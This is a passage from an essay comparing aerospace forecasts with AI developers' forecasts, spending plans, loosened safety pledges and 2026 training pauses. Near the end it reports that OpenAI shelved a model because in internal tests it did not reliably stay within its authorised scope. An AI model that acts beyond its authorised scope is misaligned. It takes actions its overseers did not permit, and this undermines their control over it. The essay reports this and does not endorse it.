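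Stine then extended it himself. An exponential curve becomes a straight line on paper with a logarithmic scale, but this one still bent upwards. A simple curve with that property is

$$v(t)=\frac{C}{T-t}$$

where $v$ is speed, $C$ a constant and $T$ a fixed date. The speed doubles every time the remaining time halves. With $T$ at 1982, the year Stine gave, it doubles between 1962 and 1972, again by 1977, again by the middle of 1979, and so on without end before 1982 arrives. An ordinary exponential never does this, however fast it grows. Stine accepted the conclusion that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that he was being too conservative. By his other curves, anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and by 1981 a single person would command as much energy as the Sun gives off.

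The prediction for 1982 did not come true, as the writer Damien Broderick noted in a mailing-list post headed *STINE*. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles per hour, and nobody travelled faster in the next fifty years. The official speed record for a jet aircraft dates from 1976. Airliners in 2026 cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958.

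The speed curve flattened partly because, at high speed, air heats an aircraft's skin and drag increases fuel use. There was also little demand for more speed in low orbit, where a spacecraft travels at about 17,500 miles per hour and climbs away from the orbit its owners want if it goes much faster. Stine knew that each vehicle has a limit but assumed that another would replace it, which is Kurzweil's argument about technology in general. In the case of speed, no such replacement appeared. Decades later George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, showed a similar chart that included the plateau and noted that people would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed. The Technium, a blog that reproduces the slide, calls that condition a "big if."

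### The supersonic airliner

Mistaken forecasts about supersonic passenger flight are harder to blame on naive curve-fitting, because in 1965 both developers' plans and the trend in airliner speeds supported them. Airliners had been getting faster for forty years. Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde in 1962, Kennedy announced an American rival in 1963, and the Soviet Union built its own supersonic airliner. Airlines took options on more than seventy Concordes.

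Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound in 1970, so the forecasts of capability were right. But only fourteen ever entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. They burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and fuel prices jumped in 1973. The sonic boom angered people on the ground, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land that same year. Congress had already stopped funding the American version in 1971.

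Agreement between the plans and the trend was weak evidence here, because the governments had based their plans on the trend. Both depended on the assumption that passengers would pay for more speed, as they had when jets replaced propellers, and nobody tested that assumption until the aircraft existed.

### Why missiles kept getting more accurate

Nuclear missiles improved as steadily as aircraft had. Around 1960 an American long-range missile could be expected to land within a mile or so of its target, and by the 1980s the best landed within about a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces the pressures and politics behind this improvement and argues that it is wrong to think of accuracy as a natural or inevitable result of technological change.

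Military aims explain much of the pressure. A missile aimed at a city hardly needs to be accurate, but one aimed at an enemy missile in a concrete silo does. Analysts summarise a warhead's power against such a target as

$$K=\frac{Y^{2/3}}{E^{2}}$$

where $Y$ is the explosive yield and $E$ the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance multiplies $K$ by four. To get the same gain from a bigger explosion, designers would have to multiply the yield by eight. The armed services that wanted to destroy silos therefore kept paying for better gyroscopes, and laboratories that depended on this work had every reason to promise more.

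Airlines bought related navigation equipment, but they stopped asking for more accuracy once pilots could cross an ocean and find the airport. They then wanted the equipment to be cheaper and more reliable. Both groups of customers bought much the same technology, but it developed along different trends because they asked for different things.

Someone who extended the missile curve in 1965 would have forecast well for twenty years. By MacKenzie's argument, the forecast would have worked because institutions with large budgets kept wanting the next improvement, much as chip makers did under Moore's law. To know how long such a trend will last, a forecaster has to find out who is paying for it and what would make them stop. Wanting the improvement isn't enough, since airliner speeds stopped rising even though four governments wanted supersonic airliners.

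### The cases side by side

| Case | Stated intention | What the trend or record implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and war | An end to war, as Orville recalled in 1917 | Nothing about use | Air forces in two world wars |
| Apollo | A Moon landing by the end of the 1960s | 1967–69, by informed opinion in 1960 | July 1969 |
| Mars, 1969 plans | A crew launched in the 1980s | Mars soon, from achievements; delay, from budgets | No landing by 2026 |
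| Space shuttle | Up to 60 flights a year | Eight or nine a year | Four or five on average |
| Reusable rockets | Much cheaper launches | Flat prices | Much cheaper launches, decades after NASA's plan |
| Musk's Mars dates | Cargo in 2022, crew in 2024 | Delays of several years | First orbit in September 2026 |
| Top speed | None for speed in general | "Near-infinite" by 1982 | Little change after 1969 |
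| Supersonic airliners | Large fleets | Faster airliners | Fourteen Concordes in service |
| Missile accuracy | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |

Kennedy's was the only dated goal met on time. He had the authority to ask for the money, Congress supplied it, and his goal was a single landing rather than a service that had to cover its costs for decades. Intentions without dates were fulfilled more often. People who wanted cheap reusable rockets or a permanent space station eventually got them, though often built by someone else and long after the first deadline.

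Forecasts based on measured records were most accurate when they stayed close to those records. GAO's estimate for the shuttle assumed only that preparation would keep taking about as long as it had, and it held for six years. Extrapolating the speed curve worked over four years but gave absurd results over twenty-nine. The Mars case also shows that the choice of record matters, because in 1969 NASA's budget and its achievements were moving in opposite directions.

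Neither developers' stated intentions nor capability trends predicted well how the technology would be used. The Wrights hoped the airplane would bring peace, and Concorde's builders expected it to attract many passengers. Both aircraft worked, but other people decided how to use them.

### How far the analogy reaches

These cases aren't a representative sample. People remember Apollo because it succeeded and the shuttle's flight rate because it fell so far short, while a satellite that launched eight months late is usually forgotten. A fair test would list every dated aerospace goal from a set period, such as 1955 to 1985, before looking up any outcomes. It would also choose the trends in advance. Speed makes extrapolation look disastrous partly because Stine's curve is so absurd. Someone who chose the cost of air travel, which fell for decades, would find extrapolation much more reliable.

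Governments paid for nearly everything in the table except SpaceX's rockets, and SpaceX itself relied partly on NASA contracts. One president could therefore abandon plans to go to Mars, and one vote in Congress could end the American supersonic airliner. AI has more funders. NASA's peak budget of almost $6 billion would be around $60 billion in 2026 dollars, while the four largest technology spenders planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A collapse like the one after Apollo is therefore less likely to start from a single decision. But these companies depend on the expectations of the same investors, who can change their minds faster than Congress passes budgets. The lesson to watch funding before achievements seems to apply to AI too.

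The speed case applies less well to AI. Engineers in the 1960s could calculate how hot an aircraft's skin would get, and anyone could hear a sonic boom. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. Electricity, chips or training data may limit its progress, or customers may reach a point where more capability isn't worth the price. Aircraft records show only that a curve can rise for more than a century and then stop, not where either of these limits lies.

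Software also moves faster than hardware. Concorde carried its first paying passengers fourteen years after the treaty that launched the project, whereas an AI company can release a model to millions of people on the day it is ready. A developer whose training run fails can often try again within weeks, while SpaceX has to wait 26 months for the next Mars launch window. AI developers' dates may therefore be wrong by fewer years than aerospace dates were, and forecasters should hesitate to apply a correction like Falcon Heavy's five-year delay. Data centres and power stations are an exception because they take years to build, need permits and run late for ordinary reasons, so plans for them are much more like aerospace plans.

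How quickly a technology is released also affects who influences its use. American regulators banned supersonic flight over land three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. They could act that early because everyone knew the aircraft was coming and Concorde needed permission to land. Customers may settle on a use for AI before any regulator has looked at that use. If so, rules will shape early use of AI less than they did for Concorde, and a forecaster would learn more from what customers want.

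## Whether AI developers have reached the goals they announced

The Moon landing met Kennedy's deadline partly because he could ask Congress for the money, whereas NASA couldn't get sixty shuttle flights a year by planning for them. If control over the outcome matters as much in AI, a developer's statements should be most accurate about its own spending, followed by its release dates, what its systems will be able to do, and finally effects on the economy. The record since 2025 loosely fits that order. But developers also tend to be vaguer about things they don't control, so it is often hard to tell whether a forecast about jobs was wrong or too vague to check.

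### Capital spending

In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets than they had forecast to investors early that year.

| Company | Plan in early 2025 | Spending in 2025 | Spending compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $100 billion or more | $128 billion | 28% higher |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | $91 billion | 22% higher |
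| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | 16% above the middle of the range |

Fortune (2025) reported Amazon's plan, and China Daily (2025) reported Meta's. Alphabet's figures come from its *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Amazon's spending is its reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow, and Meta's spending comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The table omits Microsoft because its planned and actual figures probably cover different months. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics, and Platformonomics counts $118 billion for the calendar year, but Microsoft doesn't give guidance for calendar years.

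Alphabet's finance chief called the $91 billion "in line with our expectation." A year earlier she had expected $75 billion, so she must have meant a later forecast. Amazon also raised its estimate during the year, to $125 billion according to GeekWire, which was close to the actual figure. Any company that keeps revising its forecast until December will end up close, so a fair test has to use its first forecast.

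The first plans contained information that outsiders lacked. Analysts had expected Alphabet to spend about $58 billion in 2025, according to Deccan Herald. Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion and actually spent about $91 billion. For 2026, analysts expected about $115 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars*, until Alphabet announced that it would spend $175–185 billion.

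Trend extrapolation is a harder rival to beat than the analysts were. The simplest version assumes that spending $S$ will grow by the same percentage as it did the year before:

$$\hat{S}_t = S_{t-1}\times\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_{t-2}}$$

With Microsoft left out, the totals and growth rates in the retrospective and in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* imply that the other three companies spent about $114 billion in 2023, $175 billion in 2024 and $298 billion in 2025. The rule then gives these forecasts:

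| Year | The companies' first plans | Last year's growth repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $238 billion | $271 billion | $298 billion |
| 2026 | $505 billion | $507 billion | $560 billion, if the October guidance holds |

For the kind of statement that developers control best, a rule that doesn't use their statements predicted better than the statements did in one year and about as well in the other. This result depends on the choice of rule. Extending only half of the growth rate, in the cautious spirit of Armstrong and colleagues, would have given $223 billion for 2025, which is less accurate than the plans. The full rule also can't work for long, because spending that kept growing by 70% a year would reach about $60 trillion in 2035, roughly half of the world's current annual output.

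The 2026 result isn't final. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the companies' spending plans changed between January and October. Amazon raised its figure from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet raised its range to $195–205 billion, and Meta raised its range from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. To reach the new ranges, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion. If both repeat their third-quarter spending, Alphabet will end the year at about $183 billion and Meta at about $121 billion, in line with their January plans but below their October ones.

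Even a company's spending depends partly on its suppliers and investors. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, but the company kept its spending plan. Changing the plan would be expensive. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Companies with fewer commitments can change direction quickly. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building, dropped leases and told investors that spending growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later.

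Alphabet has said only that its spending will "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more." A cut would prove them wrong, but it isn't clear whether a 10% rise would.

### Release dates and lists of misses

Elon Musk has one of the longest public records of dated product promises, and it is a poor one. At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, he said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk controlled Tesla's budget and could choose the launch date, but the cars couldn't yet drive themselves safely enough. His release date therefore depended on a forecast of when they could, as release dates for many AI products depend on forecasts of what the technology will be able to do.

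In April 2024 Elon Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Those two years are over, and people still disagree about whether any system qualifies, because he didn't specify a test. Together with his Mars dates, this prediction would justify adding several years to any date he announces, but not to dates announced by other developers.

People collect Musk's missed dates because they are entertaining, but lists made that way exaggerate how often developers fail. Suppose a company meets 70 of the 100 dated goals it announces. A critic who notices 90% of the misses and 10% of the successes will list 27 misses and 7 successes, which makes the failure rate look like about 80% when it is actually 30%. A company's own list of achievements usually has the opposite bias. As with aerospace goals, a fair count would include every dated plan, whatever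 its outcome.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its target, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the target "according to its own metrics."

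Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Between January and July, AI agents succeeded more often at the tasks its researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Those two figures measure how much the agents were used, but not how good their work was. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI had acquired much more computing power in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

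Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that the system looks more like "a parallel execution layer" around human researchers than someone pursuing ideas independently.

OpenAI's definition allows for interventions, because an intern works under direction. But it sets no limit on the amount of help, which makes the target much easier to meet. An intern may need correcting once a day, but a supervisor who has to step in every half hour is doing the work. Agents also usually needed help with tasks of less than a day, which raises some doubt about the tasks of several days that the definition includes.

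The target may have been stricter at first. Before the deadline, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven interviewed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the plan. An online summary of Heaven's article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes an intern that could "independently" handle tasks of a few days. The summariser may have added that word, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed the target. OpenAI probably met the target as defined in September, but probably didn't if the target required independence.

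OpenAI assessed its own success and had an interest in announcing it. It wrote the definition, supplied the tasks, used an AI system to judge which had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But it also published the intervention rate, which makes its claim less impressive and which a company that only wanted good publicity could have withheld.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and whether it has succeeded will probably again depend on which description of the goal is used. OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance AI research, including research on making AI safe. Fortune describes one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If in 2028 OpenAI has a system that runs excellent experiments on questions chosen by people, it could claim success under the first description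 but not the second.

Someone could decide in advance how to judge whether a developer has reached its goal. For example, outside researchers could agree on fifty open problems in 2027, give them to the developer's system and to experienced human researchers with the same computing budget, and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. Measuring whether the system can choose its own problems would be harder, but the judges could also rate research proposals.

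OpenAI also says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026. If another pause makes it miss its March 2028 goal, its engineers may still have been right about what was technically possible. But the goal should count as missed, because anyone who relied on the date would have been wrong.

### AI and 90% of the code

A developer's forecast should be less accurate than a target, since the developer isn't promising to make the forecast come true. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September of that year, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. These dates come from *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

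Amodei was wrong about when AI would write 90% of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the first window closed. Anthropic was presumably the company most likely to reach 90% early. Alphabet told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of its code, with engineers reviewing it. Amodei's forecast covered more than his own company, and the share among all the world's programmers was probably lower still.

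Amodei's forecast was much better on direction and size. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits. A forecast of 20% for May 2026 would have sounded more reasonable than Amodei's "essentially all," but it would have been about three times as far from Anthropic's figure.

This forecast is hard to score because people differ on which code to count, and AI may write a larger share of throwaway scripts than of the code a company keeps. The share is also a poor measure of how useful the AI is. As Redwood Research points out, Anthropic's employees reported that Claude was speeding them up by only 20–40% when it was probably already writing most of the code they committed. A forecaster who had known the exact share in advance, and assumed from it that programmers would become several times more productive, would have greatly overestimated the speedup.

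### Powerful AI by early 2027

In its most ambitious forecast, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's longer description of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" adds that these systems could work alone for weeks, use a computer as a person does, and run as millions of copies.

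A system could fit one part of this description and not another, for example by proving new theorems while needing constant help with a software project. To make the forecast checkable, Redwood Research inferred three abilities that powerful AI should have:

1. It could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now.
2. It could do virtually all the remote scientific research of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
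3. It could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI systems obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, Redwood Research will consider the forecast false. That deadline hasn't passed, so nobody can score the forecast yet. The test is also based on Redwood Research's reading of the forecast, and Anthropic could say it meant something weaker.

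Progress towards such systems should be visible before July 2027. Redwood Research took an existing scenario of fast AI progress, shortened its timeline to 60% of the original length, and worked out roughly what would have to happen along the way. By June 2026, AI would usually succeed at an AI company's engineering tasks that take people two weeks. By September, it would usually succeed at tasks that take many months, and engineers would be working about five times as fast. By December, AI would have almost completely taken over research engineering.

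Progress by autumn 2026 appears to have fallen well short of the September checkpoint. When OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they still usually needed help. Anthropic's own September figures show Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, which is a large share but far from all of it. The checkpoints assume fairly smooth progress, so Anthropic could miss them and still be right if a breakthrough came late in the year, but I don't think many people should count on that.

 

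Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the measured trends implied slower progress. But progress has been faster than its extrapolation of those trends, which put the 50% task horizon at 16 hours at the end of 2026. The evaluation organisation METR had already measured at least 16 hours by May. The outcome so far seems to lie between the two forecasts, though probably closer to Redwood Research's.

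Anthropic never gave a probability that powerful AI would arrive by the date it forecast. Sometimes it wrote that it "expects" powerful AI by then, and at other times Amodei said only that it "could" arrive. Redwood Research assumes that Anthropic and Amodei meant about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a 6% forecast gets 0.004, where lower is better. If Anthropic meant 25%, its score improves to 0.06, so a forecaster who stays vague can get a better score by choosing the probability afterwards.

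One failure would also say less about whom to trust than those scores suggest. If someone starts out trusting the two forecasts equally, a failure multiplies the odds in favour of Redwood Research's by

$$\frac{1-0.06}{1-0.50}\approx 1.9$$

which raises their confidence in it from 50% to about 65%. That is a real change, but it would take several such failures to justify ignoring Anthropic's forecasts.

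### Jobs

Developers have the least control over the economy, and in 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both walked back their predictions about jobs, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*. Altman said in May that he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Amodei had claimed that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but later suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and get far more done.

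Neither of these is a failed forecast. Altman's earlier statement was that "a lot of jobs will go away," with no number or date, so nobody could have scored it. It is still useful that we learn from his admission what he had privately expected. Amodei's claim was about what AI *could* do, so continued high employment doesn't contradict it.

The employment data are inconclusive. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, and some of the companies cited AI. But the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Companies may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

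The retreats aren't necessarily more reliable than the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and predictions of mass unemployment could put off investors, customers and legislators. One of Altman's stated reasons was that he had let AI answer his messages, then gone back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people. That is a sensible observation, but one person's experience is weak evidence about the labour market.

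Other executives disagree with them and with each other. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects no effect on the number of jobs. Both could be right, because Suleyman is talking about what AI can do and Huang about how many people employers will want.

Amodei's forecast about code included a number and a date, and it was wrong. His forecast about jobs also included a number but was phrased as something that "could" happen, so nobody can show that it was wrong. Scoring only checkable statements therefore penalises developers for being clear, while those who never commit to anything have no recorded errors. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for publishing dates at all, and asks it to add predictions for the months before those dates.

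## How AI developers' stated purposes and limits have changed

A developer can state something clearly, mean it, and still change its mind before the date arrives. This is the main argument for giving stated intentions little weight in long-run forecasts:

1. Evidence about 2036 is useful only if what it describes still holds in 2036.
2. A company can revise an intention in an afternoon, whereas skills, hardware and knowledge take years to disappear.
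3. So stated intentions lose their value as evidence sooner than capability trends do, and the difference grows with forecast distance.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because an abandoned intention can have lasting effects. If Drago is right that OpenAI's start as a non-profit helped bring general AI decades closer, then the founders' intention shaped the 2020s even though OpenAI later changed its structure.

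The bigger problem with the second premise is that the capability trend also depends on developers' intentions. Skills, hardware and knowledge preserve the capability that developers have already reached, but the trend continues only if companies keep spending. If every developer stopped building new models tomorrow, the models of 2026 would still work in 2036, but a forecast that extended the trend would be badly wrong.

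### How long things last

A forecaster may know only the age of a policy or trend. For a trend that nobody can explain, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

The exact version takes one assumption. Let $a$ be the thing's age and $L$ its total lifetime, and assume that the forecaster has come across it at a random moment in that lifetime. Then $a/L$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts a further $t$ years only if $L$ is greater than $a+t$, which is the same as $a/L$ being less than $a/(a+t)$. So

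$$P(\text{lasts a further } t \text{ years})=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

A one-year-old policy has a 1/11, or 9%, chance of lasting another ten years. Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 7/17, or 41%, chance. (Lindy's law has to refer to the median here. Under this formula the mean remaining lifetime is infinite, because a few things last extremely long.)

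The difference between these numbers comes entirely from the ages, so it doesn't support the mutability argument. The formula gives a seven-year-old intention the same percentage as a seven-year-old trend. OpenAI put its aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone in its 2018 charter, so that aim is eight years old and gets 44%, slightly more than the trend. Showing that intentions are especially likely to change would require evidence of how often developers have changed them.

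The rule is also crude because it uses only a thing's age, and forecasters nearly always know more than that. If a company would have to break a law to drop a policy, the policy will probably last longer than the rule predicts. A trend will probably end sooner than predicted if it has a known limit, such as the 100% ceiling on a test score.

### Four limits that developers loosened

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could pay investors, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Returns for the first investors were capped at 100 times their money. In late 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and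 California, and completed a different restructuring that October. The business is now called OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit still appoints its board.

The attorneys general could block the restructuring because American law restricts what a charity may do with its assets. That restriction probably made the non-profit's control more durable than a commitment in a blog post would have been, but it didn't preserve the original promise to do without investors' money.

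Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned using its models for "military and warfare." The revised policies still banned harming people and developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to secure software. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

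In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people," or surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the whole list of forbidden applications. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and their belief that democracies should lead its development.

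Anthropic's case is the most useful for forecasters because its pledge concerned the pace of AI development. In its original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic released the third version of the policy on 24 February 2026, describing it as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned some of its promised protections into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic did not lower any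 protections already in place.

Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it would fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might remove key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But the insider admits that the policy could easily give the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast." Many outsiders did get that impression, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes people who now regard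 safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. A forecaster who had read the exceptions carefully would have trusted the pledge less from the start.

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, OpenAI's promise to operate without investor returns lasted three years and three months, and Anthropic's pledge lasted about two years and five months. All three lasted longer than the persistence rule would have predicted when they were a year old, but none lasted ten years. Like the lists of Musk's missed dates, these cases are a biased sample, and nobody seems to have counted all the limits that developers have announced.

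In all four cases, the developer loosened a limit that would have made it lose money, customers or its competitive position. This supports the premise of Barnett and colleagues that those who refuse a useful technology come under pressure to adopt it. It also suggests that changes in developers' intentions are partly predictable. A forecaster can estimate how much a limit will hurt the company's business in five years, and expect the company to loosen it if the harm keeps growing.

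### Purposes last longer, partly because they are vague

OpenAI's overall purpose has changed much less than its limits. Altman and Pachocki still describe its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), which reports the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, uses the charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A reader of the charter in 2018 would have known what OpenAI was trying to build eight years later.

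But the same mission was compatible with being a charity, selling subscriptions and working for the Pentagon. A purpose can last because it rules out very little, and knowing it then doesn't help much in predicting what a developer will do. OpenAI's statements about how to pursue the mission have been less stable. Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* reports that in 2026 Altman published five principles on democratisation, empowerment, resilience, adaptability and universal prosperity. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* describes their language as much softer than that of an earlier statement, in which Altman had said humanity was close to building superintelligence. By including adaptability in its principles, OpenAI has in effect said that it will change its plans again.

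Some reversals in developers' stated positions are smaller than they look. In OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "difficult to stop the creation" of superintelligence. They also called for strong public oversight and suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. The Independent covered the post under the headline *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which was a smaller change from their 2023 position than a forecaster who knew only that headline would have thought.

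### The pauses of 2026

Developers had loosened many limits. Then, within about four months, the two leading American developers each held back work that they could have continued, which is not what one would expect from the competition premise.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
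| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI, autumn | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

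OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the September pause. Reuters reported that same month that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

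Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) than it had at the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

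Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It adds that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

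The best evidence that the delay was real comes from the same sceptical post. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries a greater risk of legal penalties than it would in an essay. But the only reason Anthropic gave in the prospectus was protecting its weights. Amodei added alignment as a second reason in his essay.

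Capability curves fitted in the spring of 2026 did not predict any of these decisions. Past scores can show roughly how good the next model will be, but not whether the company will release it. A trend based on public models also leaves out the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so progress can appear to slow when only releases have slowed.

### Old promises or new decisions?

Forecasters could have partly predicted OpenAI's summer slowdown from its earlier commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, gives models ratings such as High or Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the April 2025 version calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and slowed its development,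 as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anyone who had read the framework a year earlier would have had good reason to expect a delay of this kind, which they couldn't have predicted from a benchmark.

OpenAI's actions only loosely matched its promise, however. It slowed parts of Astra's development rather than halting it, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also acted before it was sure of the rating, which the rule did not require. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, both confirmed the Critical rating and declared OpenAI's safeguards good enough for release. Astra was therefore never officially rated Critical while OpenAI still considered its safeguards inadequate.

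The two-week training pause had a different basis, which OpenAI says was its general commitment to slow or stop when it can't make its systems safe enough. That commitment doesn't specify what should trigger a pause or how long one should last, so it is consistent with almost any pause and with many decisions to continue. The September pause also looks more like a response to an incident than the result of a written rule.

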